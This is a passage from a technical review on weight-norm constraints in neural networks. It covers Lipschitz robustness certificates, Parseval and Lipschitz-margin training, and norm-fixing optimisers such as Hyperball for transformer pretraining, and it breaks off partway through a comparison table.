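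The caps need careful choice. Gouk and colleagues multiplied all the tuned caps for VGG19 on CIFAR-100 by a common factor. Accuracy dropped very sharply when the caps were slightly too low, and declined slowly towards the unregularised result when they were too high. The layer-product bound may explain this difference. In a chain of 19 layers, lowering every cap by 10% reduces the bound on the whole network to about a seventh of its original value, and capping batch norm as well reduces it further. The best caps also varied so much between datasets, networks and norms that Gouk and colleagues found no typical range to start from. Someone tuning a cap by hand would do best to start too high and lower it gradually.

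Using the same cap for every layer is another compromise. When Sedghi and colleagues computed the singular values of a published ResNet trained on ImageNet, the layers nearest the input had the largest norms. A common cap would therefore restrict those layers first and might not affect later ones. Gouk and colleagues think different layers probably need different caps, but they leave open how to choose them efficiently.

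The largest gap in the evidence is scale. These studies tested spectral bounds on images of at most 96 × 96 pixels, and the only ImageNet results here are for Frobenius bounds, which came second to weight decay. If the benefit keeps shrinking as the training set grows, as it did on CIFAR-10 subsets and Street View House Numbers, it should be small for a network trained on millions of images. The bounds are more promising for fine-tuning a large network on a few thousand examples, where data are scarce. The relevant bound there limits the distance from the pre-trained weights, and it beat penalties on that distance in fine-tuning experiments by Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil.

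## Robustness to changes in the input

Norm bounds also limit how far a small change in the input can move a network's output, which matters most when an attacker chooses the change. An adversarial example is an input altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to change the network's answer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace the discovery of such examples to two groups working independently in 2013 and 2014. One group, Szegedy and colleagues, bounded how much each layer of an image classifier could amplify a disturbance, and found that the bounds were large. Random noise of the same size rarely changes the answer, so testing with noise doesn't reveal the weakness.

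Testing against known attacks isn't enough to show that a network is robust. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) note in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that new attacks repeatedly broke defences that had looked effective, including many that one 2018 conference had just accepted. This is the reason to want a certificate, which is a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the network's prediction for a given input.

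### From a margin to a certificate

Suppose a network outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Its Lipschitz constant is at most L, and on some input its margin, the predicted class's lead over the runner-up, is m. An attacker adds a change δ, of length ‖δ‖, to the input.

1. By the definition of the Lipschitz constant, the list of score changes has length at most L‖δ‖.
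2. The attacker wants to lower the predicted class's score and raise a rival's. For a list of changes of length D, the most effective choice is to lower one score by D/√2, raise the other by D/√2 and leave the rest alone. This closes the gap by √2·D.
3. The gap to any rival therefore shrinks by at most √2·L·‖δ‖. No rival can overtake the predicted class as long as

‖δ‖ < m / (√2·L)

For example, if the scores are 3.0 for cat, 1.2 for dog and 0.5 for horse, the margin is 1.8. With L = 2, the certified radius is 1.8/2.83 ≈ 0.64. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An attacker cannot change the predicted class by shifting every number by 0.011 (almost 3 of the 255 brightness levels) or a single number by 0.6. Changes larger than the radius might succeed, because the certificate is only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

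Once training has fixed L, certifying an input takes one forward pass, because the margin comes from scores the network already computes. Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a tighter certificate, which replaces √2·L with the Lipschitz constant of the network below the last layer, multiplied by the distance between the two classes' weight rows in the last layer.

A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but the prediction can still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least some chosen value.

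### Randomised smoothing

The main alternative, randomised smoothing, leaves the network's weights alone. It adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation s, the top class wins a share pA of the votes and the runner-up wins pB, the certified radius is

(s/2) × (z(pA) − z(pB))

where z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With s = 0.5, pA = 90% and pB = 10%, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64, the same as in the cat example.

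The guarantee is probabilistic because pA and pB are estimated from a sample of noisy copies. An unlucky sample could make the gap between them look larger than it is, so the certificate holds only with a chosen confidence, and higher confidence requires more copies. A certificate from a norm bound involves no sampling, so it is deterministic and covers every change within the radius.

Brau and colleagues point out that smoothing also works through a Lipschitz constant. If p(x) is a class's share of the votes at input x, then z(p(x)) is 1/s-Lipschitz for any original network, because averaging over noise flattens the function. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes smoothing and Lipschitz-constrained networks as the two leading ways to certify Euclidean robustness. Smoothing works with any existing network but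 needs many passes per prediction. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation, which makes certification nearly ten times faster.

A Lipschitz certificate is reliable only if the program computes L correctly. If power iteration stops early, L is too small and the certified radius is too large. Gram iteration avoids this error. Brau and colleagues describe how a formal check of one widely used certifier found exploitable flaws. In one demonstration, the certifier certified a network as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that distance succeeded on an even larger share of the test images.

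### Why the spectral norm

The certificate needs an upper limit L on how much the network can lengthen any input change δ. For one layer, the smallest valid limit is the spectral norm of its weight matrix. For a chain of layers, the layer-product bound gives L.

Using Frobenius norms in the product also gives a valid certificate, because a matrix's Frobenius norm is never below its spectral norm. Each layer then shrinks the certified radius by a factor equal to the square root of its stable rank. For five layers, each with singular values 4, 2 and 1, the spectral product is 1,024 and the Frobenius product is about 2,021, so the radius roughly halves. For five orthogonal 1,000 × 1,000 layers, the spectral product is 1 and the Frobenius product is about 3 × 10^7, so the radius shrinks almost to zero. After training a network under a Frobenius bound, one can still compute its spectral norms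 and use them in the certificate.

The spectral norm is the right norm only when we measure changes in the input by their Euclidean length. If an attacker may change every pixel by up to some amount, the matching norm is the largest row sum of absolute weights, which Gouk and colleagues also capped.

### Parseval networks

In *Parseval Networks*, Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) were among the first to train networks for robustness by limiting their Lipschitz constants. They show that the average loss under attack exceeds the ordinary loss by at most √2·L·ε, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant and ε is the largest change the attacker may make to the input. They therefore keep every hidden layer's Lipschitz constant close to 1.

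After each gradient step, their method applies one more update to every hidden weight matrix:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

The update changes each singular value σ of the weight matrix W to σ + βσ(1 − σ²), which raises values below 1 and lowers values above 1. With β = 0.0003, the setting used for CIFAR, a singular value of 2 falls by only 0.0018 per step. The rows of W end up nearly orthonormal. In residual blocks, the network takes a weighted average of its branches, with learned weights that sum to 1, instead of adding them.

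They tested wide residual networks with the fast gradient sign method, an attack that shifts every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction raises the loss. The table gives accuracy in per cent for each size of change, measured as a fraction of the image's norm. For adversarial training, they replaced half of each training batch with attacked images.

| Dataset and network | No attack | 0.3% | 1% | 2.2% |
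|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.63 | 90.16 | 76.62 | 67.21 |
| CIFAR-10, Parseval | 96.28 | 93.03 | 81.76 | 69.10 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary + adversarial training | 95.49 | 91.17 | 86.75 | 84.87 |
| CIFAR-10, Parseval + adversarial training | 96.08 | 92.51 | 86.89 | 84.53 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 79.70 | 65.76 | 44.62 | 34.49 |
| CIFAR-100, Parseval | 80.72 | 72.43 | 55.41 | 41.19 |
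| CIFAR-100, ordinary + adversarial training | 79.23 | 67.06 | 56.71 | 51.78 |
| CIFAR-100, Parseval + adversarial training | 80.19 | 73.41 | 58.86 | 39.56 |

Parseval networks were more accurate than ordinary ones at every size of attack, by up to 10.8 points, and lost no accuracy on clean CIFAR images. Adversarial training helped far more against the largest attacks. On CIFAR-100, combining the two methods was 12 points worse than adversarial training alone, although Cisse and colleagues recommend the combination for strong attacks. The attack used in these tests is also weak, because it takes a single step. The Parseval penalty brings the singular values close to 1 but does not strictly limit them, so it improved measured robustness without guaranteeing it.

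### Lipschitz-margin training

Since the certified radius is m/(√2·L), lowering L increases it only if the margin m falls by a smaller proportion. Tsuzuku and colleagues built this tradeoff into the loss. During training, their method estimates L from the current weights and adds √2·c·L to the score of every wrong class, where c is the desired radius. With c = 0.1 and L = 5, it adds 0.71 to each wrong class's score. The network can then lower its loss by widening the margin or reducing L. If c is too large, the best the network can do is give the same answer to every input.

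On a small convolutional network for MNIST, this raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. The median attack that fooled the ordinary network had length 0.97, so on a typical image the new network was provably safe against changes large enough to fool the old one.

Lipschitz-margin training also made the bound on L much tighter. The bound was about 40 times the steepest slope that Tsuzuku and colleagues could find in the ordinary network, but only 1.42 times the steepest slope in the network trained this way. A loose bound is therefore partly a result of ordinary training, which isn't designed to keep the bound close to the true constant.

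They also compared four regularisers on a wide residual network trained on Street View House Numbers, using a stronger attack that refines its change to the input over 100 steps. The table gives percentage accuracy by the length of the change.

| Length of the change | Lipschitz-margin training | Spectral-norm penalty | Parseval | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.38 | 98.27 | 98.30 | 98.31 |
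| 0.2 | 86.90 | 73.66 | 71.35 | 72.38 |
| 0.5 | 55.11 | 20.35 | 17.92 | 20.98 |
| 1.0 | 17.69 | 1.39 | 0.94 | 2.02 |

Controlling the weight norms alone gave almost the same robustness as weight decay. Tsuzuku and colleagues suggest this is because Parseval training and the spectral-norm penalty don't widen margins, and because batch norm can cancel their effect on the weights. Lipschitz-margin training includes batch norm in its estimate of the Lipschitz constant L.

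The median certified radius for this larger network was still only 0.029, although more than half of its predictions survived attacks of length 0.5. Modifying the architecture and targeting a larger radius raised the median above 0.08 but lowered accuracy to 86%.

### Two networks with the same accuracy

In 2025, Newhouse and colleagues compared two fully connected CIFAR-10 classifiers, each with a clean accuracy of about 45%. They trained one with Muon and a spectral soft cap, which limits the large singular values, and the other with AdamW and weight decay. The layer-product bound was 15.2 for the Muon classifier and 7,618.8 for the AdamW classifier.

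These bounds are in root-mean-square units, which divide a vector's length by the square root of its number of entries. To convert them to Euclidean units, we multiply by the square root of the ratio of outputs to inputs, here √(10/3,072) ≈ 0.057, which gives about 0.87 and 435. An input change of length 0.5 can therefore narrow the constrained network's margin by at most 0.61, whereas the bound for the other network allows up to 307.

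Newhouse and colleagues attacked the constrained network and the baseline on 2,000 test images. The constrained network's accuracy fell gradually as they allowed larger changes to the images, and stayed above the baseline's at the larger sizes. The average probability it gave the correct class started lower than the baseline's but declined slowly, while the baseline's dropped sharply.

The 500-fold difference in the bounds overstates the difference in robustness, since the product bound for a network trained with weight decay is probably far above its true Lipschitz constant. The two networks differ in optimiser as well as norm constraint, and 45% is a low accuracy for CIFAR-10, so this is a small-scale demonstration.

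### What norm-bounded ReLU networks cannot represent

*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) showed that a tight bound on the product of the layers' spectral norms excludes some simple functions. The absolute value |x| has Lipschitz constant 1, and a ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer has weights 1 and −1, the second has weights 1 and 1, and each layer has spectral norm √2. The product of the norms is therefore 2, twice the function's Lipschitz constant.

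No other choice of weights gives a smaller product bound for |x|. Huster and colleagues proved this for the row-sum norm by adding up how much a function's slope varies. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 at zero and has size 1 at each end, for a total of 4. A network with product bound k can reach a total of at most 2k, so k must be at least 2. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 needs a larger bound for every extra turn. They extend the limit to the spectral norm by assuming that it never exceeds the row-sum norm, but in the first layer of their own example the spectral norm is √2 and the row-sum norm is 1.

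*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proves that if every weight matrix has spectral norm at most 1 and the activations are ReLUs or similar, a network whose gradient has norm 1 almost everywhere must be linear. No layer can lengthen the gradient as it passes backwards through the network, so a gradient of norm 1 must keep its full length at every layer. A ReLU deletes the part of the gradient that belongs to inactive units, so every unit that affects the output must be active everywhere, which makes the network linear. When Anil and colleagues trained ReLU networks under tight constraints, most units stayed active, which left the networks less able to represent nonlinear functions.

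Their solution is an activation that preserves the gradient's length. GroupSort divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only moves values around, so it neither shrinks nor stretches the gradient. With groups of two, a network can represent |x| as follows:

1. Multiply x by 1/√2 and −1/√2, a layer with spectral norm 1.
2. Sort the pair, which gives |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2.
3. Multiply by 1/√2 and −1/√2 again and add, which gives |x|.

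The product of the norms is 1. If ReLU replaces sorting, the same norms give only |x|/2, even with the best choice of signs in the last layer.

Anil and colleagues prove that norm-constrained GroupSort networks can approximate any Lipschitz function, although Brau and colleagues caution that the result uses the largest-entry norm and doesn't carry over directly to Euclidean distance. Residual connections are an alternative to GroupSort. The layer x − 2·ReLU(x) equals −|x|, so it has Lipschitz constant 1 even though it contains a ReLU. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that residual networks built from such layers can approximate any scalar-valued 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region.

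### Orthogonal layers

The weights must also preserve the gradient. A layer with singular values 1, 0.5 and 0.25 satisfies a spectral bound of 1 but shrinks gradients in two of its three directions. To avoid this, *LipSSD* (2026), an object detector with Lipschitz-constrained layers, uses orthogonal convolutions, which keep all the singular values near 1.

Anil and colleagues make each matrix orthogonal inside the forward pass by repeating Björck's iteration, which replaces each singular value σ with 1.5σ − 0.5σ³. Over four rounds, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and then 0.999. They use two or three rounds per pass during training and 15 or more at the end. The Parseval update has the same form but takes a much smaller step.

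Orthogonal layers also tighten the layer-product bound, because they stretch every direction equally. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) argues that the product becomes a meaningful certificate once every layer preserves the gradient, and reports limited extra training time.

This constraint is much stricter than a norm ball, and as a plain regulariser it tends to reduce accuracy, as it did in Newhouse and colleagues' comparison of weight constraints. Its benefit here is that the certificate reflects more of the network's true margin.

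### Only the margin relative to L matters

Dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant L gives a 1-Lipschitz network that makes the same decisions, so it has the same accuracy and the same adversarial examples. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, use this to argue that the constraint does not in principle make a classifier worse. The margins shrink by the same factor as the Lipschitz constant, so the robustness certificates don't change. We therefore can't judge a network's robustness from its Lipschitz constant without also knowing its margins.

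A classifier can predict a class from the sign of |x| − 1. A ReLU network with a product bound of 1 can't compute this function, but it can compute (|x| − 1)/2, which has the same sign everywhere. At x = 3, the decision boundary is 2 away, but the network's certified distance is only 1. For classification, then, the restriction can reduce the certified radius without changing the decisions.

A Lipschitz cap does not by itself prevent overfitting. Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels. The cap and the scale of the loss together limit the fit. The usual cross-entropy loss decreases as margins grow, and multiplying the scores by a temperature τ before computing the loss has the same effect as raising the Lipschitz limit by τ. A high τ lets the network fit rare or awkward examples. Lowering τ widens the margins on the other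 examples, but the network no longer fits the rare or awkward ones. With a well-chosen setting, a small 1-Lipschitz convolutional network reached 88.2% on CIFAR-10 without batch norm, dropout or residual connections.

Newer training methods therefore use a loss suited to the certificate. One option is a hinge loss, max(0, √2·L·ε − m), which falls to zero once an example has a certified radius of ε. Another is cross-entropy with an adjustable temperature and an amount, typically √2·L·ε, subtracted from the correct class's score. A more recent variant gives less reward for increasing margins that are already large enough, so training concentrates on examples that are not yet certified.

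### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, reported the highest certified accuracies for Lipschitz-constrained networks on almost every benchmark they tried. Their network keeps its weight matrices orthogonal by multiplying each one by another orthogonal matrix at every update. They prove that, for a single channel with wrap-around padding, the only convolutions that preserve the length of every input are those that shift the image and possibly flip its sign. They therefore replace convolutions with a one-position shift of some channels and use the orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. The activation takes the absolute value of a fraction of the channels, which also preserves length.

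The table compares LipNeXt with two earlier designs, LiResNet and the orthogonal BRONet (2025). Some of the networks were also trained on synthetic images from a diffusion model. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Weights | Synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6 | 70.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 |
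| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet, 1 | LiResNet | 51 million | No | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| ImageNet, 1 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 41.0 | 22.4 |

A radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, is small. It covers a change of 36 brightness levels in one colour value of a CIFAR image, or of about two thirds of a level in every value. LipNeXt's best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops from 81.7% at this radius to 55.8% at three times the radius.

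LipNeXt's clean accuracy falls further below that of ordinary networks on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Ordinary wide residual networks trained without synthetic images reach about 95% on CIFAR-10. LipNeXt is about 10 points lower when it is also trained without them, and 2 or 3 points lower when it is trained with them. On ImageNet, Pokutta and colleagues' ResNeXt50 reached 76% with plain weight decay. LipNeXt is about 19 points lower at the small radius and 35 points lower at a radius of 1, despite having far more weights.

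Larger models help, but by varying amounts. On ImageNet at the small radius, LipNeXt leads BRONet with synthetic images by only half a point, with more than 20 times as many weights. At a radius of 1, its certified accuracy is 8 points higher than LiResNet's. More data also helps. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy, so each further gain of that size would require doubling the data again.

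There seems to be plenty of room for improvement in principle. Huster and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance from each CIFAR-10 image to the nearest image of another class, and found that it was at least 4.58 for 95% of them. A function therefore exists that classifies those images correctly even when they are changed by a distance of up to about 2.3, which is about 16 times 36/255. However, the function they construct only measures distances to known images, and they expect it to generalise poorly.

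Adversarial training still gives much more robustness against known attacks. Brau and colleagues report a best result on CIFAR-10 of 74% accuracy under attack, from a network trained on 300 million synthetic images. That benchmark lets the attacker change every number in the image by up to 8/255, so the total change can have a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, about 12 times the small certified radius. The 74% was measured only against attacks researchers have tried, so a better attack could lower it.

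These results are for image classifiers without attention. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with robustness certificates at comparable radii, and they think Lipschitz control in transformers is better suited to keeping training stable.

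## Norm constraints in transformers and other networks with normalisation layers

Transformers and most modern image classifiers contain normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard size. These layers cancel much of the effect of weight size, so a norm bound may not restrict which functions the network can compute. The bound still changes training, because the norm of a weight matrix determines how much each update changes its direction.

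### Scale invariance

Suppose a unit outputs 2, 4 and 6 on a batch of three examples. Batch norm subtracts the mean of 4 and divides by the standard deviation of 1.63, which gives −1.22, 0 and 1.22. With weights ten times smaller, the unit would output 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and batch norm would again give −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The loss therefore depends on the direction of the weight vector but not on its length. This property is called scale invariance, and it means that L(cW) = L(W) for every positive number c.

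Layer norm standardises each example across all the units of a layer, so it cancels a change of scale only if the change is the same for all those units. RMSNorm, a common variant in language models, divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean.

*L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) showed that scale invariance undermines the usual case for weight decay. Halving a scale-invariant weight vector leaves the loss unchanged and cuts the squared penalty to a quarter. The penalty therefore favours smaller weights but not simpler functions, and its coefficient λ has no influence on which function is best.

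A norm ball has the same limitation. If the best matrix has norm 50 and the cap is 2, the network can divide that matrix by 25 and compute the same function. The cap therefore cannot limit capacity in the sense of the generalisation theorems, which rely on smaller norms giving smaller classes of functions.

In transformers, scale invariance is only approximate for many matrices, as Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*. The normalisation layer usually comes before a block's matrices, and the block then adds its output to a running total, so doubling its last matrix doubles its contribution relative to other blocks. The query and key matrices, which attention uses to weight earlier words, are closer to exact invariance in models with QK-norm, which normalises their outputs directly.

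### How the weight norm sets the size of a step

The norm of the weights still affects training, as the norm of the stored weights does under spectral normalisation. Weights ten times smaller get gradients ten times larger, so a plain gradient step changes them a hundred times as much relative to their norm. Van Laarhoven therefore defines the effective learning rate as η/‖w‖². Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, which removes one factor of ‖w‖, so its effective learning rate is η/‖w‖.

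The gradient is orthogonal to the weights, as it is under spectral normalisation. Without weight decay, the weights therefore keep growing and the effective learning rate falls towards zero.

Weight decay stops the growth at a length that we can calculate. Let R be the length of the weights and U the length of the optimiser's direction, which for AdamW and Muon hardly depends on R. By Pythagoras, one step changes the squared length from R² to (1 − ηλ)²R² + η²U². The shrinking and the growth cancel when 2ηλR² ≈ η²U², so

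R ≈ U × √(η/2λ)

Each step rotates the weights by about ηU/R = √(2ηλ) radians. This angle does not depend on U, and it depends on the learning rate η and the weight decay λ only through their product. If ηλ is 4 × 10⁻⁴, the angle is 0.028 radians, or 1.6 degrees.

Wen and colleagues extend this to optimisers with momentum by treating the gradients as pure random noise, which is an idealisation. Momentum makes successive updates point in similar directions, so the weights grow longer and each step turns them less. For AdamW with the common momentum setting of 0.9, their formula gives 0.0065 radians per step for the same ηλ. They checked the prediction with two AdamW runs that had equal ηλ but different learning rates and weight decays (0.002 with 0.2, and 0.004 with 0.1). The two training loss curves nearly coincided. The query and key matrices they examined were about twice as large in the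 run with the higher learning rate, as the formula for R predicts.

For plain gradient descent, the same balance makes the effective learning rate proportional to √(ηλ). (Van Laarhoven prints √(η/λ), but the paper's conclusion that the best η is proportional to 1/λ requires the product.) For a small convolutional network with batch norm on CIFAR-10, settings of η and λ with the same effective learning rate gave roughly the same test error. Rescaling the weights to length 1 after every update left λ with almost no effect unless it was very large.

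*Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) measured how weight decay changes the effective learning rate in ResNet32, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100. The rate dropped tenfold over the first 50 passes through the data without weight decay, but stayed roughly constant between scheduled reductions with it. The paper concludes that this difference explains nearly all of the improvement in generalisation from weight decay in networks with batch norm.

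*Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) distinguishes an early transient phase, before the balance is established, from the later equilibrium. It also studies how differences in rotation speed between neurons help or harm training. Fixing the norm from the start removes the transient phase, which is one motivation for the methods below.

### Why the older bounds helped most beside batch norm

Scale invariance makes one of Gouk and colleagues' results puzzling. Their projection only rescales a weight matrix, and batch norm cancels that rescaling. Yet in their preprint, a spectral bound alone added about 0.6 percentage points to VGG19's accuracy on CIFAR-10 without batch norm and 2.8 points with it.

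Huang, Liu and colleagues (2017) had already described the effect of projection in *Projection Based Weight Normalization for Deep Neural Networks*. Their method resets each unit's incoming weight vector to length 1. With batch norm, this leaves the network's outputs the same and changes only the next gradient. If a weight vector has grown to length 1.5, the projection makes the gradient 1.5 times larger and the next plain gradient step 2.25 times larger relative to the weight vector's length.

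The bound may therefore have helped by preventing the effective learning rate from decaying. Gouk and colleagues compared networks trained with the bound to networks with no regulariser, whose weights could keep growing. If this explanation is right, well-tuned weight decay, which they did not test, would have given much the same gain.

They also capped the ratio of batch norm's learned scale γ to the channel's standard deviation. This stops batch norm from undoing the cap on the convolution, so the two caps together could directly restrict the functions the network can represent.

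In a plain chain of ReLU layers, however, the next batch norm also cancels most of the effect of capping γ. Van Laarhoven notes that only the scales in the last normalised layer really matter, and found no difference from penalising γ in preliminary experiments. In a residual network, γ sets how much each block adds to its input, so capping it restricts the network more. Yet in the journal version of Gouk and colleagues' paper, the bound helped the wide residual network less than VGG19 on both CIFAR datasets. This favours the learning-rate explanation, or an effect limited to the final layers, where a cap keeps the scores small and the network less confident.

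The learning rate probably doesn't fully explain the effect of bounds in general. Sedghi and colleagues found that clipping singular values improved the best result across five learning rates, even without batch norm. Clipping also changes the ratios between singular values, which a normalisation layer cannot undo.

### Hyperball

If weight decay mainly sets the angle of each step, an optimiser can set that angle directly. Wen and colleagues designed Hyperball to do this for language models, after earlier work found that Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank from about 30% to about 10% as models and datasets grew. Their method wraps around any base optimiser and keeps the Frobenius norms of the weights and the updates fixed:

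W ← R × N(W − ηR × N(u))

Here u is the base optimiser's update, N divides a matrix by its Frobenius norm, and R is the weight matrix's Frobenius norm at the start of training. The program takes a step of length ηR and then rescales the result to norm R. This norm-sphere constraint applies to the attention and feed-forward matrices. Embeddings and normalisation gains keep their ordinary Adam updates, because their size can carry information.

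A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with the initialisation Wen and colleagues use has R ≈ 31.6, so with η = 0.01 each step has length 0.316. A step at a right angle to the weights turns them by about 0.57 degrees (arctan 0.01). In *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training*, An, Li and colleagues (2026) derive the general rule that this kind of update turns the weights by an angle of about η√(1 − a²), where a is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the update. In a run with 330 million weights and a constant learning rate, the measured angle stayed flat, so the learning rate schedule in effect sets how far the weights turn at each step.

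Hyperball need not exclude any functions, according to Wen and colleagues, because a normalisation layer can absorb the missing scale. RMSNorm has a learned gain γ for each activation, and a matrix placed after it computes

W(γ ⊙ RMSNorm(h))

where h is the incoming activation and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Multiplying W by c and dividing γ by c gives the same output. If a function needs W to have norm 60 and Hyperball fixes it at 30, the gain can double instead.

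This argument works for one matrix with its own gain. In a standard transformer, one RMSNorm usually feeds the query, key and value matrices together, so its gain can't compensate for each of them separately. QK-norm reduces the problem by making the scales of the queries and keys irrelevant. Measurements by An and colleagues suggest that the restriction is mild in practice. In a model with 600 million weights, a fivefold increase in the fixed Frobenius norm changed the validation perplexity only from 15.30 to 15.33, and the learned gains were smaller when the norm was larger. (Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better. A token is a word or piece of a word.)

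### What Hyperball gained

Wen and colleagues trained models of 1.2 billion weights on one to eight times the amount of data that a standard scaling law recommends for that size. They calculated that AdamW would have needed about 10% more tokens to reach the same loss as Muon with weight decay, and 20–30% more to match Muon with Hyperball. Hyperball's advantage over AdamW grew with the length of training. Hyperball runs started slightly worse than runs with weight decay and overtook them as the learning rate fell.

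The best learning rate also transferred better between model sizes with Hyperball than with weight decay. The researchers varied depth from 4 to 512 layers and, separately, width from 128 to 2,048 units, with 10 billion tokens per run. Across these sizes, the best learning rate varied by a factor of at most about 1.4 with Hyperball and by a factor of 2 to 4 with weight decay. Neighbouring learning rates in the search differed by a factor of √2 ≈ 1.41, so a drift of 1.4 is the smallest change the search could detect. Better transfer lets engineers tune a small model and reuse the setting for a large one.

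A third experiment trained a model of 130 million weights on 1 billion to 128 billion tokens. The researchers fitted a curve to the best validation loss at each data size and extrapolated to unlimited data, which gave an estimated loss of 3.065 with Hyperball and 3.079 with weight decay. This difference, about 1.4% in perplexity, depends on the curve fit, but Hyperball also had the lower loss at every data size measured.

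Hyperball helped Adam more than Muon on a small public benchmark that counts training steps. AdamW needed 5,625 steps to reach a validation loss of 3.279, and Adam with Hyperball went below that in 4,875. Muon took 3,325 steps with either Hyperball or weight decay, and its final loss was only 0.0008 lower with Hyperball. This fits the finding that Hyperball's benefit to Muon grows with scale, but it also shows that there is little to gain on a small model with well-tuned weight decay.

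### Frobenius or spectral control

Wen and colleagues chose the Frobenius norm partly because rescaling to it takes little computation. Fixing the spectral norm instead directly limits how much each layer can amplify any input. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with Frobenius norm 31.6 can have a spectral norm anywhere between 1 and 31.6, so fixing the Frobenius norm doesn't prevent a layer from greatly amplifying one direction.

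Xie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere*, make this case using μP, a set of scaling rules that aim to keep activations the same size however wide the network is. The rules require the spectral norms of both the weights and the updates to scale as √(outputs/inputs). Muon satisfies the rule for updates but lets the weights drift. Their spectral-sphere optimiser controls both, using a radius R equal to √(outputs/inputs) times a tunable constant. Each step works as follows:

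1. Estimate σ1 and its directions u1 and v1 by warm-started power iteration, and rescale W so that σ1 = R.
2. Among all updates of spectral norm 1, find the one that lowers the loss fastest without changing σ1, to first order. This is Muon's orthogonalisation applied to the gradient plus a multiple of u1v1ᵀ, and a bisection search finds the right multiple.
3. Subtract ηR times that update from W.

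Unlike an orthogonality constraint, this fixes only the largest singular value, and the others can take any value up to R.

On a model of 1.7 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, Muon needed 12% fewer steps than AdamW to reach AdamW's final loss, and the spectral-sphere optimiser needed 19% fewer. All three used the learning rate that suited AdamW best, which Xie and colleagues say was too low for the other two. However, the spectral-sphere optimiser's bisection search made each of its steps about 11% slower than Muon's. At the reported step times, Muon would reach the target loss in about 10% less time than AdamW, and the spectral-sphere optimiser in about 8% less.

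A simpler version, MuonSphere, omits the search and rescales the weights to the sphere, which adds only 1% to Muon's step time. Its average score on a set of language benchmarks was 56.19%, against 56.35% for the full method, 55.26% for Muon and 54.75% for AdamW. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from fixing the norm. Xie and colleagues recommend MuonSphere when limiting computation matters most. Spectral control improved stability more clearly than benchmark scores. Some activations under AdamW grew about 100 times as large as under the spectral methods, and in a 200-layer model AdamW's loss spiked frequently while the spectral-sphere optimiser's stayed smooth.

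Under Muon without weight decay, the spectral norm grows mainly because the longest row of the weight matrix gets longer. In *Muown*, Lion, Hübler and colleagues (2026) write the squared spectral norm as the squared length of the longest row multiplied by a factor that measures how closely the rows align. For two rows of length 1, the spectral norm is 1 if they are at right angles and √2 if they are parallel. In a model of 500 million weights, the longest row and the spectral norm grew together, while the alignment factor rose briefly and then levelled off. Freezing the row lengths at their starting values stopped the systematic growth of the spectral norm.

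The optimiser trains the row lengths as separate variables, which limits how much they change per step without setting a fixed cap. It reached lower perplexity than Muon on models of 124 million to 2.7 billion weights and was less sensitive to weight decay. The max-norm rule capped the same row lengths in 2012, which suggests that neither the full spectral norm nor the Frobenius norm is necessarily the best quantity to fix.

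An and colleagues compared the two norms directly, testing their own optimiser, MACRO, alongside the others. MACRO removes the part of the gradient that would change the norm, applies Muon's orthogonalisation, takes a step proportional to the radius and rescales the result onto the sphere. The table gives validation perplexity by model size, averaged over five runs.

| Optimiser | Fixed norm | 240 million weights | 600 million | 1.2 billion |
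|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | None | 20.72 | 15.37 | 12.99 |
| Muon with Hyperball | Frobenius | 20.55 | 15.23 | 12.92 |
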